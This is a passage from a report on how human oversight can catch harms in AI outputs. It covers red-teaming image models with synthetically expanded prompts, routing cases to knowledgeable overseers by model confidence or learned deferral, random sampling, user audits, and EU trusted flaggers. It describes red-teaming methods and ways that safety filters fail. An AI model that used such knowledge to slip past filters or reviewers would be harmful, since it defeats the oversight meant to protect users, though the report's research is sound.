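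This produced 27,650 prompts in about 12 hours of computing, while collecting the originals had taken months. The new prompts mentioned 535 places, up from 58, partly because there were almost 28 times as many prompts. The researchers gave the prompts to five image models and checked the pictures with three automatic filters.

| Filter | Pictures flagged, original prompts | Pictures flagged, expanded set |
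|---|---|---|
| NudeNet (nudity) | 41% | 31% |
| Stable Diffusion filter (sexual content) | 15% | 36% |
| Q16 (violence, hate and other content) | 18% | 12% |

The new prompts did worse by two of the filters and better by the third. The 2026 paper extends the method to three datasets and reports success rates similar to those of human prompts, with about 20 times the geographic and demographic coverage.

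Coverage here means how many places and groups the prompts mention, not whether anyone from them recognised a harm. A prompt about Kano would increase coverage even if the filters missed whatever people there found wrong with the picture. Quaye and colleagues also warn that gaps in the original prompts can carry over, and that models may rely on stereotypes when they have little information about a culture. The submissions from students in Ghana, Nigeria and India would probably be better seeds for finding local harms, if local people also judged some of the resulting pictures.

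### Few ratings and new harms

Small groups leave few ratings to learn from. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses a filtered version of the toxicity collection with about six raters per comment. If a group made up 5% of the raters, only about 26% of comments would have a rating from at least one member. Programs can estimate the missing ratings from those of similar raters, but this may erase the differences that made the group worth asking. Gordon and colleagues block juries for which the collection has too few suitable raters and advise developers to collect more data. That is better than making up an answer, but developers still have to find more of these scarce raters.

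Belonging to a group doesn't guarantee knowledge here either. If most members of a group would miss an insult, a program that perfectly predicted their average rating would miss it too. A developer could train the program only on ratings from people who had passed a test of the relevant knowledge, but even fewer people would qualify.

More ratings will not help if the harm is new. Jury learning uses a juror's ratings of similar comments to predict their reaction to a new one. The Chicago post about "Jay Smokin" looks like many harmless posts about marijuana, so a program trained on the experts' earlier ratings would probably predict that they would pass it. An expert who had just heard about Jay's death would know not to pass it, but ratings made before he died could not include that knowledge.

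### When a prediction replaces a person

A real juror can ask for more context, object to the question or change her mind. If a company uses a prediction instead, she can do none of these things and may never learn what verdict the company attributed to her. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compare this to the way other people have long spoken for disabled people. For example, relatives and carers have called for medical treatment for autism when autistic people wanted accommodations and less stigma.

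Gordon and colleagues worry that companies could use simulated juries to avoid blame for their decisions. They want companies to publish the make-up of each jury and remain accountable for the verdicts. Publication would let people challenge the choice of jurors, but neither publication nor better predictions would mean that anyone from the groups represented had agreed to the decision. Amin and colleagues accept that in high-stakes cases, a direct decision by the people affected may matter more than statistical accuracy.

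Predictions are easier to defend when the harm is familiar and affects a large group whose members have already rated a lot of similar material. A website might use such predictions to sort millions of comments that no person would otherwise check, as long as people could appeal to a human.

These predictions may be most useful for deciding when to ask a person. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sending comments to human moderators when the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority, or when its members probably disagree with each other. They also suggest using the predictions to choose which comments need more ratings from a community. A mistaken flag would take up some of a moderator's time, which is less serious than leaving a threat online because the model judged it wrongly. But a prediction that nobody in the group would object should not count as the group's approval.

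## How can a case be routed to an overseer who knows the harm?

Routing means deciding which overseer judges which case. A person, a rule or a program has to pick out the cases that need a matched overseer and decide which overseer to ask.

Routing a case to the right person doesn't require understanding the harm. In Chicago, where the students and the experts often disagreed about hand gestures, a program that detected gestures without interpreting them could have sent all 572 posts containing one to the experts, who would then have judged 31% of the posts instead of all of them. But the program would have missed "Jay Smokin", which has no gesture in it.

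### Routing by topic or target group

The simplest rule is to send each case to people who match its topic or the group it concerns. This is easy when someone has already stated the topic. In Google DeepMind's red-teaming exercise, for example, the attacker's instructions named the group to target, so the organisers knew whom to ask. A person who reports a post can also tick a box to show what is wrong with it. Most output has no such label, so a program has to infer the topic.

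This can go wrong even when the text names the group. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models on 421 sentences, each in seven versions that differed only in the group mentioned. All four models were over 95% accurate on the full set of tests the sentences came from, with hateful and harmless cases weighted equally. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

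The models' explanations suggest a reason. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group. It made this switch in 22 of the 30 sentence patterns where it missed the version about women. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but a router that relied on Hy4 to identify the target group might treat such a sentence as personal dislike and never send it to a woman.

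A router with a fixed list of topics could also miss harms that the list leaves out. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that did not mention immigration status, Hy4 missed 13 hostile statements about immigrants that it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. Similarly, the Nigerian participants who objected to a picture of a cat's eye had no category that fit their objection, so a router using the same categories would have had no basis for sending them the picture.

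### Routing by the AI's confidence

Another rule lets an AI system judge the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this rule on the task of deciding whether 1,918 sentences from answers written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid judgments that agreed with the most common one. People recruited online, whom the researchers had screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts, rated the same sentences.

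If the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote of the human raters decided. Otherwise the AI's answer stood.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| People on the 280 least confident cases, AI on the rest | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but on those 280 sentences they scored 71.3% and the AI scored 60.5%. Jain and colleagues say that handing these sentences to people worked because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and people struggled less with the same sentences.

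The gain is smaller than it could have been because many of the AI's mistakes never reached a person. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, with about 111 in the 280 sentences that people checked and the other 125 in sentences it was more confident about. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the cut-off might work slightly less well on new ones.

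Raters became more accurate when they saw search results and quotations from websites without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When they saw those too, they did better on the sentences the AI had got right and worse on those it had got wrong, so they gained little overall. The evidence alone stopped helping once the raters had more practice and their average unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A matched overseer who knows more about a harm than the AI does may also judge more accurately without seeing its opinion.

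#### Why calibration matters

Calibration is the match between how confident a judge is and how often that judge is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 60% confidence to its judgment in each of 100 cases, it should be right in roughly 60 of them. An overconfident model might assign 90% to the same cases, and a router that sends a person only the cases below 62% would then send none of them.

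*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models as content moderators and found that all six were overconfident, though the models were small and are now dated. Rescaling all of a model's confidence scores together reduced calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6, which would help a router that uses a fixed cut-off. But rescaling leaves the cases in the same order, so a router that always sends the least confident 15% to people would send the same cases as before. That router depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Sending the least confident cases to people lowered the error rate on the remaining cases for every model, but by very different amounts.

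Good calibration on average is not enough either. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall calibration error, but it missed 54% of the harmful items, and its confidence was much less accurate on harmful items than on harmless ones.

Suppose a model is 95% confident about each of 1,000 posts and is right about 950 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. If all 50 mistakes are on posts with local hand signs, its confidence is useless for routing, because those posts have the same score as the others. The company would find the problem only by checking the model's confidence on hand-sign posts separately, using labels from people who can read the signs.

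Newer models can have the same weakness. Wang and Song found that MiniMax M3.1 Flash reported at least 0.9 confidence in 84% of its mistakes. DeepSeek Flash did much better, with a randomly chosen right answer having higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. Yet DeepSeek was one of the two models that missed hateful sentences about women most disproportionately. On average, the models were about as confident in their mistakes about women as in their other mistakes. A confidence cut-off would therefore probably catch a similar share of the mistakes about each group, and women would still have more than their share of missed harms.

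Language can matter in a similar way. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a safety classifier that used the same cut-off for flagging text in every language. Speakers of each language mostly faced either missed harms or false alarms, depending on how well the classifier was calibrated in that language.

#### Disagreement as a sign of doubt

A router can also flag cases that several judges would decide differently. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five copies of a model decide whether each of 1,000 posts in a hate speech collection should be taken down. Each copy had instructions to emphasise a different concern: harm prevention, context, community rules, free expression or the law. The researchers used differences in the copies' verdicts and written reasons to try to identify the quarter of posts that human raters had disagreed about most. On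 a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.72, while a single model's stated confidence scored 0.61. The method also beat measuring only how much the reasons differed, but not when all five copies had the same instructions.

The copies of the model split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so disagreement was too common to be a routing rule by itself. The copies also had the same knowledge, and Wawer and Chudziak accept that the copies may share blind spots. If the model has never learned that a gesture is an insult, even a copy that emphasises preventing harm will let it through.

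Finding a contested case doesn't settle who should judge it. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for Reddit moderators that predicts how each moderator would vote and recommends a panel when they seem likely to disagree. In a simulation using toxicity ratings, sending a third of cases to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. With data closer to real moderation, 60% of cases had to go to panels for a similar result. But the system does not ask particular moderators to vote, so a panel could discuss a remark about disability without including anyone who is disabled.

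*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) suggests sending uncertain cases to the reviewers whose judgment a model is least likely to replicate. This should favour people who know something the model does not. It could also favour careless reviewers, because their answers are hard to predict too.

### Learning whom to ask

If a company has a record of each overseer's past decisions, a program can learn from it which cases to leave to the AI and which to send to whom. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, describe the problem as assigning each case to an expert in a way that balances accuracy against cost. In its simplest form, the program chooses the overseer *j* with the lowest value of

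*e*ⱼ(*x*) + λ*c*ⱼ(*x*)

Here *x* is what the program can observe about the case, *e*ⱼ(*x*) is the estimated chance that overseer *j* will judge it wrongly, *c*ⱼ(*x*) is the cost of asking that overseer, and λ (lambda) is the weight given to that cost. The AI can be one of the overseers, with a cost close to zero.

Suppose a generalist costs 1 unit, a matched overseer costs 5, and λ is 0.02. For a post with a hand gesture, the program estimates that the generalist has a 30% chance of being wrong and the matched overseer 10%. The generalist's total is 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 and the matched overseer's is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, so the post goes to the matched overseer. For a post about football, the chances of error might be 5% and 4%. The totals are 0.07 and 0.14, so the post goes to the generalist.

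Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, use a version that can consult several people at once. Their program gives each expert a weight for each case, written *D*(*x*), and combines the experts' answers into a single probability, *ŷ*, that the post is offensive. Training looks for the weights that minimise

E[−*y* log *ŷ* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *ŷ*)] + λ*D*(*x*)·*c*(*x*)

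E is an average over cases, and *y* is the correct label, 1 for an offensive post and 0 for any other. The bracketed part is small when the combined answer is confident and right, and very large when it is confident and wrong. The last part adds up the experts' costs according to their weights. The researchers train an AI classifier at the same time, so it can concentrate on the cases it handles best.

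They assume that the human experts also have information, *w*, that is not available to the program, such as their background or training. This information makes the experts worth asking, but the program can't use it to decide when to ask them. The program can learn that local experts do better on posts with gestures, since gestures are part of *x*. If the only sign of a threat is that Jay is dead, and that fact is part of *w*, the program has no basis for sending the post to a local expert.

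#### A test with real people

*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021), an earlier paper by the same researchers, tested learned deferral with real people. They paid 170 crowd workers to judge 1,471 Twitter posts, some in African American English, with about ten workers judging each post. Of the workers, 75 were more accurate on the posts in African American English, by 7.1 points on average, and 92 were more accurate on the other posts, by 8.5 points. Workers' overall accuracy ranged from about 38% to 98%, so choosing an accurate worker could matter much more than matching workers to a dialect.

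A classifier alone was 78% accurate and learned deferral raised this to 85%, but a simple majority vote of everyone who had judged a post was right about 87% of the time. When the program had to select a smaller committee, it did at least as well as the classifier only if the committee had around 60 places. Keswani and colleagues think this is because 50 to 100 past decisions per person were too few to show what each person was good at. An overseer matched to a rare harm might take years to judge that many cases of it.

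#### When most of the experts are wrong

The earlier paper measured accuracy against existing labels, but a company may have no correct labels to train on. The 2022 paper addresses situations where the only available labels come from the same experts who judge the cases. Treating the panel's verdict as correct and giving more weight to the experts who agree with it would reduce the weight of those who read a post correctly when most of the panel misreads it.

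If three-quarters of the experts always judge posts in dialect A correctly but can only guess about dialect B, and the other quarter are the reverse, an expert chosen at random will be right about 87.5% of the posts in A and 62.5% of those in B. Keswani and colleagues prove that further training on the experts' own verdicts does not shrink this gap. In Chicago, a program trained this way on a panel with more students than experts could have learned to ignore the experts' judgments of hand signs.

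They solve this by starting with a hint about which experts are likely to judge which cases well, for example by giving more weight to experts who write in the dialect of the post. Training can then adjust the weights. They tested this on about 25,000 Twitter posts with 40 simulated experts, of whom 30 were better at standard English and 10 at African American English. Each was 30 points less accurate on the other dialect. The hint named two suitable experts for each dialect, and the program chose five experts at a time and took a majority vote.

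Two versions of the method were 82% and 83% accurate, compared with 79% for panels chosen at random. The gains are modest, especially since the results varied by several points from run to run. Most of the improvement was on posts in standard English, where accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, even though most of the simulated experts were already better at those posts. Accuracy on posts in African American English rose from 87% to 88% or 90%.

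The simulated experts also made their mistakes at random, so a majority vote could cancel many of them out, but real outsiders tend to misread a hand sign in the same way as each other. The experiment is still some evidence that a weak hint can help, but somebody has to supply it. If nobody at the company knows that a harm exists, no one there can say who would be good at recognising it.

#### Specialists whom the program rarely needs

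Learned deferral can also underuse people with unusual knowledge. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) notes that a small subset of experts often gets most of the cases. If only one post in 1,000 contains a certain harm, a program that never sends posts to the relevant specialist loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy and saves the specialist's fee. A company that wants to catch the harm has to penalise missing it much more heavily than an ordinary mistake.

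Keswani and colleagues (2021) spread the work more evenly by leaving each expert out at random during part of the training, so that the program could not depend on a few favourites. This protects those experts from overwork, but it does not teach the program when to consult a rare specialist. Overseers also take holidays and leave their jobs. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) offers a method that adapts to such changes, though in one of its main tests the experts were groups of image labels to which the researchers had assigned artificial areas of expertise.

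### Asking each specialist about one field

All of these rules try to find the right person for a case. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) avoids this search when the aim is to measure an AI system's accuracy. Its multiple-choice questions are ones no single expert can answer, such as which of several kinds of disease a patient has, and each option belongs to one specialist. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the answer lies in that person's field. A cardiologist who cannot identify the disease may still be able to rule out heart disease.

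If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the right answer. If the specialist says no, they know one wrong answer, and they check whether the AI chose it. Let *K* be the number of options and *q* the share of these rejected cases in which the AI avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. The AI's accuracy, *A*, is then approximately

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

Suppose there are four options, and a specialist has ruled out one of the three wrong ones, each with equal probability. If the AI avoids the rejected option 90% of the time, it chooses that option 10% of the time. Each wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the rejected option, so the AI is wrong about 30% of the time. Its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%.

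Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one, so this method needs more answers. To match the precision of an estimate from fully labelled questions, it needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many. That is about 3.9 times as many in the example, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on a model that sorted summaries of medical papers by type of disease. They estimated the model's accuracy at 70.4% from the fully labelled questions and 68.8% from the rejections. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the two estimates were much further apart, at 19.4% and 10.8%. Combining both kinds of label usually gave steadier results. No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers used the existing answer key to work out what a perfect specialist would have answered, whereas real specialists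 would sometimes be wrong or unsure.

#### Why this does not carry straight over to harm

The formula works only if each question has exactly one right answer, but an output can contain several harms or none. A message might threaten someone and also insult them for being disabled. If the disability specialist says yes, the method records "ableism" as the right answer and marks the AI wrong for answering "threat", although both answers are correct.

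Harmless outputs cause a more serious problem. Suppose a company employs specialists in threats, ableism and religious offence, and adds "no harm" as a fourth option. Nobody specialises in "no harm", so nobody ever rejects it. An AI that always answers "no harm" will therefore never choose a rejected option. Its *q* will be 1, and its estimated accuracy will be 3 × 1 − 2 = 1, or 100%. Whenever a specialist said yes, the company would see that the AI had missed a harm, but the estimate would still be 100% because it uses only rejections.

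Some harms also have no specialist. If the company has never heard that some people associate cats with witchcraft, it will not have hired anyone to look for this. Its three specialists could all truthfully say that the picture of the cat's eye is outside their fields, and the picture would look harmless. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that fields can overlap and that their method does not suit problems that are hard to write as multiple-choice questions.

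A company could drop the formula, ask every specialist whether each output contains a harm in their field, and treat the output as harmful if anyone says yes. This would allow for outputs with several harms or none, but it would be expensive, and false alarms would add up. If ten specialists each raised a false alarm on 5% of harmless outputs, independently, about 40% of harmless outputs would be flagged by at least one of them.

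Yin and colleagues choose specialists at random, and this part of their method does carry over. It lets a case reach the right person even if nobody suspected it. Random checks could do the same for harmful outputs, as the next section discusses.

### How much a router can add

A simple model shows why the router matters so much. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a generalist catches 40% of a certain harm and a matched overseer catches 85%. The router sends a share *r* of the harmful cases to the matched overseer, and the generalist judges the rest. The share of harm that they catch between them is

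0.85*r* + 0.40(1 − *r*)

| Share of harmful cases sent to the matched overseer | Share of harm caught |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 50% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 100% | 85% |

If a generalist catches 40% of the cases that need a matched overseer, and a matched overseer catches 85%, a router that identifies only a fifth of those cases raises the total caught from 40% to 49%. A matched overseer who caught 95% would raise the total only to 51%. Training the generalist to catch 50% would instead bring it to 57%, and doubling the share of cases the router sends to the matched overseer would bring it to 58%.

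The formula also assumes that the cases the router sends are no easier or harder than the others. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful outputs. The generalist would catch 400 of them, and the matched overseer would catch the same 400 plus 450 of the other 600. Sending 200 of these outputs to the matched overseer could catch anywhere from 0 to 200 more than the generalist would alone, depending on how many of the 200 are among those 450.

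| The 200 harmful cases that the router sends | Total caught, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All from the 400 that the generalist would catch | 400 |
| A typical mix | 490 |
| All from the 600 that the generalist would miss | About 550 |

A router that looks for slurs and explicit threats will mostly send cases that a generalist would have caught anyway, so the matched overseer would review many cases accurately but add almost nothing. A company that wants to improve its router should therefore look for visible features shared by the cases that matched overseers caught and generalists missed. In Chicago, those features would have included hand gestures.

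The router will also send some harmless cases. Suppose the 1,000 harmful outputs are among 100,000 in total, and the router sends 5% of the harmless ones along with a typical 200 of the harmful ones. The matched overseer would have to judge 5,150 outputs, and the company would catch 90 more harms than the generalist would have caught alone, or one additional harm for about every 57 judgments.

The company's own records could make the scheme look much better than it is. If someone later identified the 30 harmful cases the matched overseer missed, the records would show that she caught 170 of the 200 she received, or 85%. The generalist would catch 320 of the other 800 harmful cases and pass the remaining 480 as harmless, and nobody who knew the harm would have seen them.

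## How can oversight find harms that its routing does not recognise?

A company needs other ways to reach people who would recognise the harms its router misses. It can send these people random samples, listen to users who find problems themselves, give outside organisations a right to be heard, or let communities revise the list of harms it looks for.

### Random samples

Random sampling works even when a router is certain that an output is harmless, because chance decides what the overseer sees. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 carries a certain harm and a matched overseer catches 85% of the cases she reads. Each random output then has a 0.001 × 0.85 = 0.00085 chance of producing a catch, and the chance of at least one catch in *n* outputs is

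1 − (1 − 0.00085)ⁿ

If she reads 1,000 outputs, the chance is 57%. She would have to read 3,523 to raise it to 95%. A generalist who caught only 24%, as the two Chicago students did together, would have to read about 12,500 for the same chance.

If her specificity is 90%, she will flag about 350 harmless outputs among the 3,523 and about three harmful ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of her flags would be right, so somebody has to read the flagged cases again. A second matched overseer with the same accuracy would reduce the false alarms to about 35. He would also reject some real cases, which lowers the chance of a confirmed catch to 92% if the two make mistakes independently. To get back to 95%, the company would need to start with about 4,150 outputs.

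Reading 3,523 outputs at two minutes each takes about 117 hours, which a large company can manage. But someone who knows Chicago's gangs may see nothing wrong with a picture of a cat's eye, so covering 20 communities equally well would take about 70,000 readings. Finding a harm that occurs once in 100,000 outputs would take a single kind of overseer about 350,000 readings.

A company can reduce these numbers without knowing what the harm is, as long as it has some idea where to look. If the harm appeared in 1 in 100 of the pictures that people in Kano requested, an overseer from Kano would need to look at only 351 of them. She should also be able to describe what is wrong in her own words, since a fixed list of harms would leave out the ones the router misses. One drawback is the loss of privacy, because in a small community an overseer reading a random conversation might recognise the person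 who wrote it.

Sampling can also show how much a router misses. If the overseer read a sample of 3,523 outputs that the router had passed and found no cases of the harm, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 carried it. This assumes that she catches 85% of the cases she reads, which is hard to check for a harm nobody has identified yet.

### Reports and audits by users

Users see far more output than paid overseers can. When Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic cropping favoured white faces over Black ones, they tested it with various pictures and built on each other's findings. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) points out that experts can test only the hypotheses they think of. Stanford HAI reports that laypeople who used the team's tool to examine Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, found the problems experts already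 knew about and some new ones.

*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) studied how people find such problems. Its 23 participants searched Google Images for harmful bias, then spent two weeks recording anything suspicious they found online. They submitted 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. Only 77 described a problem as both harmful and caused by an algorithm. Some weak reports were to be expected, because the researchers had encouraged people to report things they were unsure about and paid $5 per report, up to $30.

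People's own experiences shaped what they noticed. One report complained that a search for "person with disability" mainly showed people with canes and wheelchairs. In a workshop about the reports, a participant said that her family had searched online for a child's symptoms before an autism diagnosis, and that results like these could mislead someone in that position.

Other participants accepted what they saw. One thought the results for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while many others complained about the lack of diversity. Seven used search results as evidence about the world, including one who saw mostly women in a set of results and concluded that the field must be mostly female. A biased system can therefore make its bias look normal to the people who might have reported it.

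Comparing outputs can make a bias easier to see. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website that shows the results of two prompts side by side. In 40-minute sessions, 45 students at an American university used it to test the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 74% of their 164 reports compared prompts. A student from Pakistan had seen nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until a comparison showed that the pictures of "Indian people" were of much better quality.

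The website also offered examples of known harms. Students who viewed more examples reported problems at a higher rate, but many of their reports were close variations on what they had seen. Although the site showed students which topics were neglected, race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups. The researchers chose students partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early prototype, and people from those communities might have looked for different harms.

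#### What developers could use

Deng and colleagues showed the reports to ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI in industry. The practitioners valued explanations of why an output was harmful and to whom. One also liked a tick box that let users say a report concerned their own identity, because it added credibility without requiring detailed personal data. Several wanted a severity rating. Dozens of reports were hard to interpret, perhaps because the form did not ask how someone would use the image. The practitioners only imagined using the reports at work, so the study does not show whether such reports lead to repairs.

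Some of them wanted to prioritise reports that surprised other users, and one explained that surprise predicts media attention. This would favour harms that outsiders find shocking over those they don't understand.

Checking reports by majority vote creates a similar problem. Deng and colleagues asked 84 crowd workers whether they could understand why each reporter considered an output harmful. On average, about 80% could. But every member of the research team understood a few reports that most crowd workers did not. The researchers suspect that these came from people whose groups had few members among the crowd workers. A company that discarded such reports would lose some of the ones it most needed, so it should send them to a matched overseer instead.

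The students tried about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents suggest prompts, point out possible failures and draft the report. This could save a lot of work, but an agent that doesn't recognise a harm won't point it out, and users may stop looking beyond its suggestions.

User reports also depend on the output reaching someone who would report it. The abusive husband whom the Seattle faith leaders worried about has no reason to report the chatbot's "ruling", and his wife may never see the conversation.

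### Organisations with a right to be heard

An organisation can report problems on behalf of people who are unable or afraid to report them. The European Union's Digital Services Act formally recognises some organisations as "trusted flaggers". Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* that Article 22 requires online platforms to give priority to these organisations' notices within their area of expertise and decide on them without undue delay.

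National regulators award trusted flagger status. Applicants must show that they are competent, independent of the platforms, and careful, accurate and objective in their reporting, according to *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026). Regulators can suspend or revoke the status if a flagger's notices are poor. The European Commission says flaggers must also publish annual reports on their notices and what the platforms did about them.

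Article 22 entitles a flagger to a prompt decision, but the platform may still leave the content up. The article covers only illegal content, which excludes most patronising compliments and mistaken pictures of Diwali. Because it applies to online platforms, it would probably cover a publicly posted AI-generated picture, but not a chatbot's private answer.

#### The record so far

Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* that there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 EU countries by 6 November 2026. There had been 46 about a year earlier, when Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed representatives of seven. They conclude that trusted flagger status makes platforms more likely to act on a notice, and quicker to do so. However, they did not speak to any platforms, and some interviewees described platforms that ignored them or rejected their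 notices.

INHOPE reports that one flagger, Point de Contact, classified 45,086 pieces of content as illegal in 2025. The overall removal rate was 97%, but only 64% for intimate images shared without consent. Without similar figures for ordinary users' reports, it is hard to tell how much its special status as a flagger helped.

The role takes a lot of time and comes with no funding. One organisation spent more than 200 hours on an application that took six or seven months. Another could report only ten links at a time to one platform, through a page that expired after an hour. e-Enfance's own report on the system (2026) distinguishes six levels of compliance among online services, with Meta, TikTok, Discord and eBay at the top because they have dedicated portals that track notices.

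These costs matter most for small communities, which may not have an organisation that can afford to apply. Flaggers also keep to the areas they registered for, so a new kind of harm may fall outside every registered area. Sekwenz and colleagues worry that neglected groups will remain neglected while everyone else assumes the law has solved the problem.

A flagger may also have its own interests. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, monitor social media for content linked to people smuggling and seek trusted flagger status. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and 27 other groups asked the Commission to withdraw the plan (Gullo, 2026, *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*). Frontex may well be good at recognising smugglers' advertisements, but it is a government body with an interest in what people say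 about borders.

Companies can set up voluntary schemes that also cover legal but harmful content. A study for the Commission found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms. The company running a scheme can usually choose whom to admit and what to do with their reports, so outsiders have less of a right to be heard.

### Revising the list of harms

Even a good report may achieve little if a company has no category for it, which was the problem with many of the objections from students in Ghana, Nigeria and India. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined where such categories come from by interviewing 22 people who create or reuse datasets for red teaming language models. All had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so their practices may differ from those of large AI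 companies.

Ten of them reused existing datasets, and usually adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. One participant considered a dataset representative because it included examples from every category in a published list, but that check cannot reveal gaps in the list. Another, who was creating a dataset about stigmas, asked people for suggestions and read research papers. His team then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. Such a filter could easily exclude the Korean prejudice against regional universities from the dataset.

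Participants often did not specify whom a risk would affect. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, though one thought scholars in the humanities and social sciences would be more sensitive to some of the issues.

Two participants studied people's conversations with AI systems. One chose 22 risk categories before testing began, while the other collected examples of users trying to trick a chatbot and then sorted them into six types. Choosing categories in advance keeps a study focused on its goals but can miss unexpected harms. Categories drawn from examples can cover such harms, but they depend more on the judgment of whoever sorts them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend developing categories with specific groups of users, although they did not test whether this finds more harms.

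A company could keep its fixed categories and add a box for "something else". Every few months, people from the communities concerned could sort the reports filed there and propose new categories with examples. The company could then search its past outputs for similar cases, have matched overseers check them, and use the results to improve the router. A single complaint about a cat's eye could then affect how the company handles thousands of later pictures.

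A new category helps only if the router can tell what belongs in it, so posts like "Jay Smokin" could still get through.

### How the methods compare

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, since no study seems to have tested all four methods on the same system.

| Method | Main cost | Speed | Risk of abuse | Harms it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | Thousands of readings for each community | Days or weeks | Low, because nobody chooses the cases | Rare harms, and those the chosen overseers don't recognise |
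| User reports and audits | Users' time, and staff to check reports | Hours, if someone reads them | High, because groups can organise false reports | Harms that users never see or consider normal |
| Trusted flaggers | Accreditation, monitoring and paperwork | Months to set up, then fairly quick | Moderate, but serious if a powerful body gains the status | Legal harms, and those outside every flagger's area |
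| Revised categories | Community meetings, new labels and retraining | Months | Moderate, because a group could have criticism of itself labelled as harm | Harms that depend on facts the router lacks |

Oversight should always include random sampling because it doesn't rely on anyone complaining. User reports can reduce the number of pictures to review by showing where to look. If several people in Kano complained about different pictures, the company could take its next sample from there. If 1 in 20 of those pictures had a harm that a local overseer would recognise, she would need to review only 59 for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

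These methods are unlikely to work quickly for a harm that people cannot yet describe, like the one Carmita Wood suffered. An overseer might overlook it in a sample, and a user might assume the problem was hers alone. Giving users somewhere to compare experiences could help. WeAudit included a discussion forum, where 17 of the students posted 62 comments over three weeks. Seven of the nine most active commenters had submitted only one or two reports, and some said they preferred discussing other people's findings to looking for their own.

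## Whose judgment should decide when overseers disagree?

Even when a case reaches the right people, they can disagree and the wrong view can prevail. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic insults for effeminate men, with a caption explaining that the writer wanted to reclaim the words. Other users reported the post three times and the writer appealed twice, so five moderators reviewed it in turn. Two allowed it and three removed it. The Oversight Board, which Instagram's owner Meta set up to review its moderation, ruled in *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) that removing the post was a clear error.

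All five moderators spoke fluent Arabic, but fluency doesn't guarantee familiarity with how queer Arabs use these words. Under Meta's procedure, the most recent reviewer's decision stood. A majority vote would also have removed the post, by three to two. A company could instead give more weight to overseers who know the harm, have an arbitrator compare their reasons, let the affected group veto a decision, or record the conflicting verdicts without choosing between them.

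### Majority vote

A company can count votes without knowing anything about the voters. This works well if the voters are about equally likely to be right, are right more often than not, and make their mistakes independently. It fails people who suffer harms that only a few overseers recognise.

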